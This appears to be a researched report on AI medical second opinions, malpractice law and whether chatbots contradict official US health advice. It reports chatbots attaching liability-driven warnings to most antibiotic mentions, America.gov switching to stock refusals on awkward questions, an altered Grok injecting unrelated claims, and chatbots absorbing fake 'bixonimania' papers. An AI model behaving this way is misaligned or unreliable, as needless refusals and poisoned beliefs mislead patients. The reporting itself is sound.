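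But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and eight of the 40 were in cases without the reassuring line. If the chatbot had simply been agreeing with the relatives, nearly all of the changes caused by their remarks should have been towards less urgent care. Nearly all of the changed advice also stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. The result shows that irrelevant remarks can change the advice in a close case, and second opinions are often about close cases.

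The experiment doesn't show what would happen if Ruth herself insisted for twenty messages that her doctor was wrong. That would be a harder test, and closer to how a distrustful patient might behave.

### Trials with real patients

The closest thing to a trial of Kennedy's idea took place at a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, in a month-long experiment that covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. The effects on those who used it would be about five times as large.

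This may be because, in the conversation logs, the chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for recommending a harmful drug than an unnecessary test.

Patients may well have benefited, because doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics. They were also slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this could be chance. The researchers found no sign of short-term harm, but they could not rule out that some patients missed medicines they needed or paid for useless tests. A chatbot that warns nearly every patient against drugs is giving general advice that only some of them need.

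Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The doctors also found these patients less compliant, but easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. The patients deferred less to their doctors, which is roughly what Kennedy hoped for, but whether that is good for them depends on how often the doctors were right.

Patients seem to benefit more clearly when a chatbot helps them prepare for an appointment. In the Google study by Tan and colleagues, 74% of people who used a chatbot designed for this felt ready for their visit, compared with 57% of those who used a plain one. However, the patients' ratings did not significantly correlate with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so feeling prepared is not evidence of good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another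 trial, in which a chatbot took patients' histories and suggested diagnoses and tests before they saw a specialist. Chen and colleagues found that this shortened the consultation and improved coordination between doctors.

### People with no doctor to ask

Many people cannot easily get even a first medical opinion. According to DHInsights, OpenAI has reported that about 70% of health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Late at night, the alternative to a chatbot is usually to use a search engine or wait.

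This is the strongest practical argument for AI advice. It only requires the chatbot to be better than a search engine, not better than a doctor, but in the Oxford experiment the chatbot was no better than a search engine. I expect a current model that asks good questions to do better, but we need the results of the Chinese and Lahore trials to know.

### What the Gleason case can show

The best-known example of a useful second opinion from AI is Morgan Gleason's new diagnosis from ChatGPT, which got her into a clinical trial, according to the article the Cicero Institute reposted.

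If the new diagnosis is right, this single case proves that a chatbot can find an answer in a long record after doctors have missed it for years. The case also had a practical result, unlike most online diagnoses.

It can't show how often this happens. OpenAI says that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, a figure quoted by Chen and colleagues. If the chatbot corrected a serious misdiagnosis for just one in a million of them, there would be 230 such stories a week, and it would still be useless to almost everyone. People whose chatbot suggested a wrong disease, and who found out after a few pointless tests, rarely make the news. (The same applies to horror stories about chatbots, which also come without a count of everyone else.)

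The case also doesn't show that AI was necessary, since a specialist who spent a day on the same records might have reached the same conclusion. Morgan was also far from a typical patient, with carefully kept records and a mother who works on health technology. To learn more, researchers would have to follow a large group of patients who upload their records, including those whose chatbot agreed with the doctor, and check months later whether the doctor and the chatbot were right.

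### How human second opinions compare

Researchers have measured how often second opinions from human doctors change a diagnosis. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) studied 6,791 patients who sought second opinions through a national programme in which specialists reviewed their cases. The second opinion changed the diagnosis for about 15% of patients and the treatment for about 37%. In a smaller study of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, Van Such and colleagues (2017) found that the final diagnosis was clearly different for 21%, more precise for 66% and the same for 12%.

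These figures support part of Kennedy's case, because they suggest that first diagnoses are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and that a second opinion is worthwhile. But people seek second opinions mostly when a case is difficult or going badly, so the figures are not error rates for doctors in general. A changed diagnosis is also not always correct, although the second doctor often has new test results and can see how the illness has developed.

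A chatbot could easily match the 15% by disagreeing with the doctor often enough. None of the studies of patients using chatbots measured how often the chatbot is right when it disagrees, which is what matters. A specialist who disagrees can also order the test that would settle the question, but if a chatbot disagreed, Ruth would have to persuade her own doctor to order it.

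## Is it malpractice for a doctor not to consult AI?

Under US law as of late 2026, a doctor does not commit malpractice merely by failing to consult AI. A patient who sues has to prove harm, and no court decision, statute or medical board rule appears to make consulting AI part of a doctor's duty. It could become part of that duty if competent doctors come to use AI routinely.

Felipe Millon of OpenAI told the summit that it "is" malpractice "today" not to get a second opinion from AI. Read literally, this is a claim about current law, and it is wrong. The similar remark that Kennedy attributed to Sam Altman is also wrong if Altman meant current law, but defensible if he meant what the law should be.

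OpenAI has been more cautious in responding to a lawsuit. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued the company and Altman, alleging that months of advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a massive blood clot in the lungs. His claims include negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, Medical Economics (2026) reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). Millon could reply that a second opinion is not a substitute for the first. Even so, a doctor might reasonably ask why the law should require anyone to consult a product whose maker gives that warning.

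### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements, and the patient must prove all of them:

- **Duty:** the doctor had taken the person on as a patient.
- **Breach:** the doctor's care fell below the standard of care.
- **Causation:** the breach probably caused the injury.
- **Harm:** the patient suffered an injury that a court can compensate.

Most of the argument in court is about breach and causation. Judges and jurors don't know how a competent cardiologist treats chest pain, so each side usually calls doctors as expert witnesses. A patient may not need an expert if the mistake is obvious, such as a sponge left inside after surgery. The experts draw on guidelines, research, hospital policies and their own knowledge of what colleagues do. Courts traditionally treated customary practice as nearly decisive, but many now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done and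 treat custom as strong evidence. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, endorsed letting juries sometimes find customary practice inadequate.

A new technology normally becomes part of the standard of care gradually. A few hospitals try it, studies show that it helps, specialist societies recommend it and insurers pay for it. Eventually an expert can truthfully testify that competent doctors use it. No official announces the change, and the standard may differ between a university hospital and a rural clinic.

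A patient whose doctor never consulted AI would also have to prove causation, by showing that the AI would probably have given the right answer and that the doctor would have acted on it. The AI's answer would be hard to prove because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, and its maker may have replaced the model before the case reaches court. The defence could also cite Goh's trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses.

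### The glaucoma case

Courts have occasionally required a precaution that the profession had not adopted. Barbara Helling saw two eye doctors in Washington state for years about what seemed to be trouble with her contact lenses. They did not measure her eye pressure until 1968, when she was 32, and by then glaucoma had permanently destroyed much of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it.

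In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held the doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's custom. The judges reasoned that the glaucoma test was simple, cheap and harmless, so the rare young patient with the disease was entitled to it. This is the best precedent for Millon's position, because a chatbot query is also cheap and might catch a disease that the doctor had no particular reason to suspect.

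But courts elsewhere have mostly declined to follow *Helling*, and Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a law meant to restore the professional standard. The comparison with AI is also weak because what mattered most to the judges was that the pressure test was harmless, and wrong advice from a chatbot can do harm. The judges were too confident even about the pressure test, since many people with high eye pressure never develop glaucoma and some people with glaucoma have normal pressure. A judge who ordered doctors to consult AI could be similarly overconfident about a technology that is much harder to assess.

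### What the rules required by late 2026

Existing rules mostly deal with doctors who choose to use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that makes doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendations. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis but requires them to tell the patient they are using it and review the records it creates. HHS added a duty in a non-discrimination rule before Kennedy arrived. The AMA complained in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that the rule created new liability for doctors whose algorithms cause discriminatory harm.

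These rules add obligations for doctors who use AI but not for those who don't. In a review that was not comprehensive, the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) described current regulation as a patchwork of rules, most of which apply to AI in every sector and don't mention health care. In 2024, the AMA had listed liability for the "use or non-use" of AI as a question for state policy, so the possibility Millon raised was not new to doctors' lawyers.

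### Ruth's doctor, right and wrong

Ruth, the tired patient in Ohio, also has a heart condition. Suppose her doctor's software reads her record and warns that she may have an underactive thyroid. He dismisses the warning and orders no blood test, and months later she is in hospital with severe thyroid failure. If the warning was correct, she has a good case without arguing that doctors must consult AI. A thyroid test is ordinary for a patient with months of unexplained tiredness, so her expert could say that the doctor fell below the standard of care even without the software. The warning weakens his defense further because he can't claim that the possibility never came up.

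Now suppose he orders the test, finds the thyroid problem, and asks the software about treatment. It recommends a full dose of thyroid hormone from the first day. Doctors usually start patients with heart disease on a low dose, because a sudden full dose can strain the heart. He follows the software's recommendation, and Ruth has a heart attack. Her expert will say that a competent doctor would have started with a low dose, and the doctor can't defend himself by saying the software suggested the full one.

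In a February 2026 podcast that Littrell quoted, Richard Anderson, chief executive of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, discussed doctors who follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care. He said that if the patient does badly, the doctor has "by definition" violated the standard, but if the patient does well, there is no damage and no lawsuit.

The imbalance remains even if the AI is right. Suppose a full starting dose would have been better for Ruth. Her doctor gains no legal advantage by prescribing it, even if she recovers quickly. If he starts with a low dose and she recovers slowly, he has a strong defence because he gave the usual care. A doctor who thinks mainly about lawsuits should therefore refuse unusual advice, even from a system that is right more often than he is. Anderson expects this to slow the use of AI in treating patients.

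"By definition" is a little too strong. Many states protect a doctor who follows an approach that a respectable minority of the profession accepts, and a doctor may have good reasons, independent of the AI, for an unusual decision. More importantly, Anderson's argument applies only to advice that departs from usual practice. The thyroid warning called for an ordinary step that Ruth's doctor had overlooked, and taking it would have protected them both. Much of the value of a second opinion probably comes from catching such oversights, and the imbalance Anderson describes gives doctors no reason to avoid that.

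### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Jurors may be less suspicious of AI than Anderson's argument suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, rejecting it did not lower the doctor's risk of liability, according to Healthcare IT News.

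This counts against Anderson's assumption that a doctor is safer sticking to usual care. However, online survey respondents don't hear several days of expert testimony about what usual care is. Lawyers also consult experts before deciding which cases to bring, and most claims never reach a jury. Anderson could therefore be right about which doctors patients sue even if jurors would treat the two kinds of doctor alike.

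*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence more broadly, as showing that lay jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI advice. Its own trial extended the question to legal systems where court-appointed experts decide liability.

Drawing on the 2021 results, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both studies, suggested that doctors use their judgement about nonstandard recommendations but accept them when in doubt. He also warned that the findings concern liability once harm has occurred, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. That is a serious limit, because doctors have to choose a treatment before knowing how it will turn out. The choice that looks best to a jury after an injury may not be the one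 that makes injury least likely.

In one study, two groups of mock jurors, 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. Some read that an AI had missed it too, and others that the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the problem. They were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI was wrong, according to Xi and Shroff's (2025) summary of the study. Ignoring an alert looks less careless if most of the system's alerts are false alarms.

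The order of work also matters. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 and announced by Penn State, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alert. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist first read the scan alone, then looked again with the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 282 participants. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors were apparently giving credit for effort. A second reading takes time, though, and the doctor Kennedy described has only six minutes.

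In all the versions with AI, the radiologist or doctor already had the AI's answer. The experiments therefore give little guidance on how jurors would treat a doctor who never consults AI, which is the case Millon was talking about. They even suggest a reason not to consult it, since doing so can leave a record of a correct warning that a patient's lawyer can show to the jury if the doctor ignored it. As long as failing to consult AI is not itself a breach, some doctors may decide that it is safer not to.

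### The AMA's liability framework

In late October 2026 the AMA published a framework for deciding who should pay when AI used in patient care causes harm. It divides responsibility among doctors, AI developers, and the organisations that deploy AI, such as hospitals. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These contract terms can make a customer cover the vendor's legal losses.

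The AMA went further in November. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reported that the association called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor required doctors to use a particular product, it would be responsible for harmful errors from its use.

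The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check the data behind it. The association is also worried about contracts. In an Alabama wrongful death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, for example, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

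The AMA is a doctors' lobby, and the proposal would shift costs from its members to others. The AMA's argument is still reasonable, because a company that tests and updates a system is better placed than a family doctor to find its faults. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Hospitals also want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

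Much depends on the words "as intended". If the instructions tell the doctor to check every recommendation, Ruth's doctor did not use the software as intended when he prescribed the full dose without checking it, and the shield would not protect him. If the instructions allow him to rely on the software, Ruth would have to recover her losses from its maker, which could be harder than suing a doctor with malpractice insurance. The proposed insurance requirement would help if she could prove what went wrong inside the system.

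### Will AI become part of the standard of care?

Anderson said in the same interview that "eventually, AI will become the standard of care," though he expects the change to be "piecemeal" and to vary by place and by system. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also raised the possibility that AI will change what counts as reasonable practice.

The strongest argument for this is that many doctors already use AI and could easily check a diagnosis with it. Littrell reported that in an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 doctors released in 2026, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. That doesn't show that doctors customarily get second opinions from AI, because the survey also counts doctors who use it only to write up notes. But doctors who already have the software open can ask it about a diagnosis in a minute or two. If such a check reliably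 catches serious mistakes, it will become hard for an expert to defend skipping it.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this reasoning in a 1947 case about a barge. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a check takes $5 of a doctor's time and prevents a $1 million injury once in 100,000 visits. It saves an average of $10 a visit, so omitting it looks negligent. But if one check in 20 also leads to a needless $200 test, the average cost rises to $15 a visit, which is more than the check saves. The numbers are invented, but they show why AI's accuracy on written cases can't settle the legal question. A court would also need to know how often the AI raises false alarms in practice and what doctors do about them.

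This favours narrow tools over general chatbots. A hospital can measure how many brain bleeds a scan-reading program catches and how many false alarms it raises, then require its radiologists to use it. An expert could describe that practice precisely to a jury. "Checking AI", the phrase Kennedy attributed to Altman, could mean asking any of several chatbots, with any part of the patient's record and any wording of the question. Courts will probably have to decide whether a radiologist should have used a scan-reading program well before they decide whether Ruth's family doctor should have asked ChatGPT.

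## Would AI contradict official health advice, as Kennedy expects?

AI would contradict official health advice when the research contradicts it, which is only partly what Kennedy expects. A well-informed chatbot should reject some of what officials told Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Kennedy's own department now issues the official advice on childhood vaccines, and on the main dispute, whether vaccines cause autism, leading chatbots tend to give the mainstream medical answer instead of the department's.

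### What Kennedy predicted

Kennedy gave masks, social distancing and vaccines as examples of advice that AI would let people check. He said that if somebody claims a vaccine prevents transmission and infection, or that "you need to take it to protect your grandmother", AI "may say it actually doesn't do that" (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

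There is a reasonable argument for this expectation. Officials have sometimes been wrong, or have sounded certain about things nobody had established. They also have a motive to simplify, because a message full of caveats may persuade fewer people. Most people can't interpret a vaccine trial and have had to trust the official summary. An AI that can interpret the trials, and isn't promoting a health campaign, could point out an exaggeration the same day officials make it.

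For Kennedy's expectation to hold, the research has to show that the officials are wrong, and the AI has to report the research rather than the officials' account of it. His three examples differ a good deal on the first condition.

### Masks

US health officials overstated the evidence on masks in both directions. In February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at keeping people from catching the virus. Robert Redfield then led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency that issues advice on vaccines and infections. That September he told senators that a mask was "more guaranteed to protect me" than a vaccine. Nobody had yet published results from a randomised trial of masks against COVID-19.

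The best-known review is by Jefferson and colleagues (2023) for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. They concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to how many people get a flu-like or COVID-like illness. The pooled risk was 5% lower with masks, but the result was compatible with anything from 16% lower to 9% higher.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, described the results as inconclusive and said it was inaccurate to take them as proof that masks don't work, as many people did. The trials mostly tested the effect of asking people to wear masks, and many participants didn't comply. In the largest one, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. This result gives governments a rough estimate of what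 a mask campaign can achieve, but it is little help in estimating how well a close-fitting mask protects someone who wears it all the time.

A good chatbot should therefore contradict both Adams and Redfield, and also anyone who told it that masks are useless.

### Social distancing

Kennedy has a stronger case on the American rule to stay six feet apart. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease adviser during the pandemic, told congressional investigators in January 2024 that the figure "sort of just appeared". He later said he meant that no clinical trial supported that specific number. The CDC cut the distance to three feet for most classrooms in March 2021.

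There is evidence that keeping a distance helps, though the evidence for six feet specifically is weak. Chu and colleagues (2020) pooled observational studies of COVID-19 and two related viruses and found much lower odds of infection among people who stayed at least one metre (about three feet) from an infected person. People who keep their distance may be careful in other ways, so the true effect is probably smaller than the studies suggest. An AI consulted in 2020 could usefully have told people that distance helps but nobody had shown six feet to be the right amount.

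### COVID-19 vaccines

Kennedy's best example of official overstatement is the claim that vaccinated people could not catch COVID. In March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, who had succeeded Robert Redfield as CDC director, said the agency's data suggested that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". In July President Joe Biden said on television, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations."

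Pfizer's original trial had found the vaccine 95% effective against symptomatic illness, but it wasn't designed to measure transmission. Walensky had some basis for optimism, since a CDC study of health and other frontline workers had just found the mRNA vaccines 90% effective against infection with or without symptoms. But that protection was incomplete and didn't last. Feikin and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies done mostly before the Omicron variant and found that between one and six months after vaccination, effectiveness fell by about 21 percentage points against infection but only about ten against severe disease. The decline was much steeper with Omicron. In England, Andrews and colleagues (2022) found that two Pfizer doses were 65.5% effective against symptomatic illness after two to four weeks and 8.8% effective after about six months.

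The vaccines did reduce transmission for a while. Eyre and colleagues (2022) traced the contacts of infected people in England and found that people infected after two Pfizer doses were 68% less likely than unvaccinated infected people to pass on the Alpha variant, and 50% less likely to pass on Delta. This benefit also shrank within three months.

Suppose Ruth, the 61-year-old in Ohio, asks a chatbot whether getting a COVID-19 shot would protect her elderly mother. An accurate answer would be that, for a few months, it may slightly lower her chance of infecting her mother, but the stronger reason to get it is to protect Ruth herself, because she has a heart condition. This answer would contradict Biden. It would also contradict Kennedy if he meant that vaccination does nothing to protect a grandmother, although he would be right that it doesn't reliably prevent infection.

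All of this evidence came from mainstream scientists, as did the evidence of the vaccines' rare harms. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and a prominent critic of Kennedy, lists several of these harms in *RFK Jr.'s Next Move* (2026), including heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and dangerous clotting after Johnson & Johnson's. An AI can correct officials on these points because experts have already done the studies.

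### Vaccines and autism

On autism and vaccines, official advice has moved away from the research. On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on the subject, which had said that studies showed no link. *CDC Website Changed To Include False Claims That Link Autism And Vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) reports that the new text calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines.

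No study can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine on autism, but a large one can show that any effect must be very small. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not, and the result was compatible with anything from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The study covers only one vaccine, which leaves the CDC some room to argue about others. But a World Health Organization review in 2025 also found that vaccines do not cause autism, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research programme had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

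Many paediatricians have stopped sending families to the CDC for vaccine information, as Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*. Kennedy predicted that patients would use AI to check officials who tell them to trust the experts, but the experts and the officials now disagree about vaccines.

### What chatbots answer about vaccines

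Published tests have concentrated on vaccines, so there is little evidence of what chatbots tell people about masks or distancing.

In the most recent test, which was informal, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT questions a hesitant parent might ask, such as whether the measles vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food protects against measles. Ross (2026) reported in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. This was eleven months after the CDC changed its page, so the new official wording had evidently not changed ChatGPT's answer.

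The testers then tried to get help with refusing the vaccine. ChatGPT offered to separate papers on real side effects from those that had been contradicted or retracted, but then listed no papers. When asked what to tell a doctor to support the decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help write questions. It did find a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children. The center did not name the model version or report how often it repeated each question, so the test gives examples of ChatGPT's responses but doesn't show how consistent they are.

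A larger study was less reassuring. In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions in each of five subjects, worded to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Two experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). Vaccines were the chatbots' best subject, but epocrates reported that 22% of those answers were still problematic, which is 11 out of 50. An answer could count as problematic because it was incomplete, so those 11 were not necessarily against vaccination. The models were also more than a year and a half old when Kennedy spoke.

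Researchers at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain compared chatbots with search engines on common health questions. The chatbots' answers were often more focused, but 10% to 15% were inaccurate, according to Vaccines Today's *Top marks for AI in tackling vaccine myths*. When asked whether vaccines are linked to autism, OpenAI's GPT-4 replied that there was "no credible scientific evidence" of a link. Marcos Fernández-Pichel, one of the researchers, praised that answer in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*.

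Chatbots make mistakes about vaccines, but their reported answers on autism agree with the research. Frequent chatbot users were nevertheless more likely to believe vaccine myths in a KFF poll of 2,480 US adults, even after accounting for age, education, race and party, according to AInauten's *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds*. The poll can't show that chatbots caused the beliefs. People who distrust doctors may be more inclined to ask a chatbot, or they may ask leading questions and remember the parts of the answer they like.

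### Why AI usually repeats mainstream findings

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. If thousands of papers, textbooks and guidelines report that vaccines do not cause autism, the model learns that sentences about vaccines and autism usually continue that way. Claims to the contrary are also common online, so companies train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. Perrone reported that OpenAI and Anthropic use feedback from doctors for this, which rewards answers that doctors consider correct. Many chatbots also search the web before they reply, and when they do, they tend to rely on medical journals and health agencies.

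Ezekiel Emanuel argued in August that medical AI will probably outperform doctors at cognitive tasks, but he objects to Kennedy's speech. He told Perrone that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, he said, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". He added that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says", which good AI will not do.

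Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but he expects it mostly to reinforce professional recommendations rather than the contrarian views that Kennedy often favours. "Democratization is good," he said, but it means spreading "the best science we have".

HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology, and that Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their own health data and compare it with the evidence. This is a fair answer for the thousand-page record. If Ruth's chatbot flags an abnormal thyroid result that her doctor overlooked, it contradicts her doctor by applying medical expertise, so Emanuel's point is no objection to that use. But Emanuel was responding to Kennedy's line about officials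 who say "trust the experts", and Hilliard's reply doesn't answer him there, because the evidence she wants patients to compare their data with is largely the work of those same experts.

Emanuel's description leaves out that the literature is not the same as official advice and often changes sooner. By the spring of 2022, an AI with access to new research could have told people that two doses gave little lasting protection against Omicron infection, even if an official's slogan the year before had suggested otherwise. It could also point out that a guideline rests on weak trials. Kennedy is right to expect this sort of correction. An AI trained on the literature is much less likely to discover that decades of studies are wrong about autism, because that would require evidence beyond the existing studies.

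### Can a government or company steer the answers?

A company can steer a chatbot's answers at several stages. It chooses the training text and the people who rate the answers, writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and decides which websites the model may search. It can also add a filter that blocks certain subjects. Changing the training is slow and expensive, but a company can rewrite the instructions or add a filter in minutes.

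In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A subtler change, such as an instruction to present vaccine safety as an open debate, would be harder for users to notice.

A government can pressure AI companies because they want its contracts. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order did not mention vaccines, and a requirement to be truthful is hard to object to, but officials judge which models comply.

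Outsiders can also influence the answers by publishing false material for the models to absorb. In 2024 researchers invented an eye disorder called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online, including one with the line "this entire paper is made up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within weeks chatbots were describing it as a real condition. But an invented disease is an easy case, because no genuine research contradicts the fakes. Anyone trying to change what models have learned about vaccines and autism would have to outweigh decades of studies.

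It would be easier to restrict which sources the chatbot uses.

### The government's own chatbot

On the day of Kennedy's speech, the White House launched America.gov, an AI assistant advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok helped with its development. Gounder pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A parent who used it to check the CDC's vaccine advice would therefore be relying largely on the CDC.

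According to Defend Public Health, Offit has argued that America.gov gives false and biased information about vaccines. He wrote that AI is a powerful source of accurate answers "in the right hands", but not in the hands of the current federal government. Its summary of his post includes no example of a false answer.

Other tests partly support him. Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics in its first day or so. It got some right and some wrong. Legum reported an accurate answer that was awkward for the administration. In August, at an event with Kennedy, Trump had said that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the United States did not require 72 shots, that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

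Offit's criticism is therefore too broad if he meant all of the site's vaccine answers, but the site could still get some wrong. Official sources include the CDC's rewritten autism page as well as older pages based on better evidence, and the answer may depend on which of them the system retrieves. If HHS rewrites more pages, a chatbot restricted to government sources will have fewer accurate ones to find, even if nobody changes the AI.

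The launch also showed how quickly an operator can change what a chatbot will discuss. At first, America.gov answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it began replying that it could not answer "political questions", according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026). Legum reported that it also stopped answering a question about grocery prices that afternoon, but answered such questions again that evening. The next day, some users got answers about the election and others got refusals, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). Chatbot answers vary from one attempt to the next, but a stock refusal appearing within hours on several embarrassing subjects looks more like a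 new filter than chance.

CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, asked the White House about the answers that contradicted Trump. An unnamed official replied that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide more features and "the most accurate information from the federal government", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official also said the administration had been clear about the 2020 election, but did not mention vaccines in the reported reply.

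## Who objected to the remarks, and why?

Six physician organisations objected that claims like Kennedy's damage patients' trust in doctors. Some of his own supporters objected that AI companies had helped pay for the event where he spoke. The two groups are unlikely allies, since many of these supporters joined Kennedy's movement because they distrusted organised medicine.

### The joint statement

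The American Medical Association (AMA), the American College of Physicians (ACP), the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American Academy of Family Physicians and the American Academy of Pediatrics published their statement the day after the speech. The original is on ACP's website as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The page is dated 1 October, but Littrell reported that the groups issued the statement on 30 September.

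They criticised the claim that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, and the suggestion that nobody can trust physicians to make decisions without consulting it first. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust".

The statement named no one, but the first claim is very close to what Kennedy said on stage, and the suggestion about consulting AI matches the malpractice remarks by Millon and, by Kennedy's account, Altman. Leaving out names made the statement easy for Kennedy to ignore. The organisations may have done so because his department runs Medicare, which pays many of their members, but that is only a guess.

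The groups wrote that physicians evaluate patients "in context", ask questions, exercise judgement and "take responsibility for the care they provide". They also wrote that AI has "tremendous potential to provide new tools and insights", and that "pitting physicians against technology" does not help. The title uses "augmented intelligence", the AMA's preferred term for AI, which implies that the software helps a person to think rather than replacing them.

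ACP (2026) had taken this position a month earlier, when it announced an ethics paper concluding that AI can make care better and more efficient, but that doctors' use of it must rest on clinical integrity and professionalism.

### Trust and accuracy

The organisations mainly object to the effect of such claims on patients, and they could be right even if the claims are true. If AI is better informed than Ruth's doctor, some loss of trust in him is justified.

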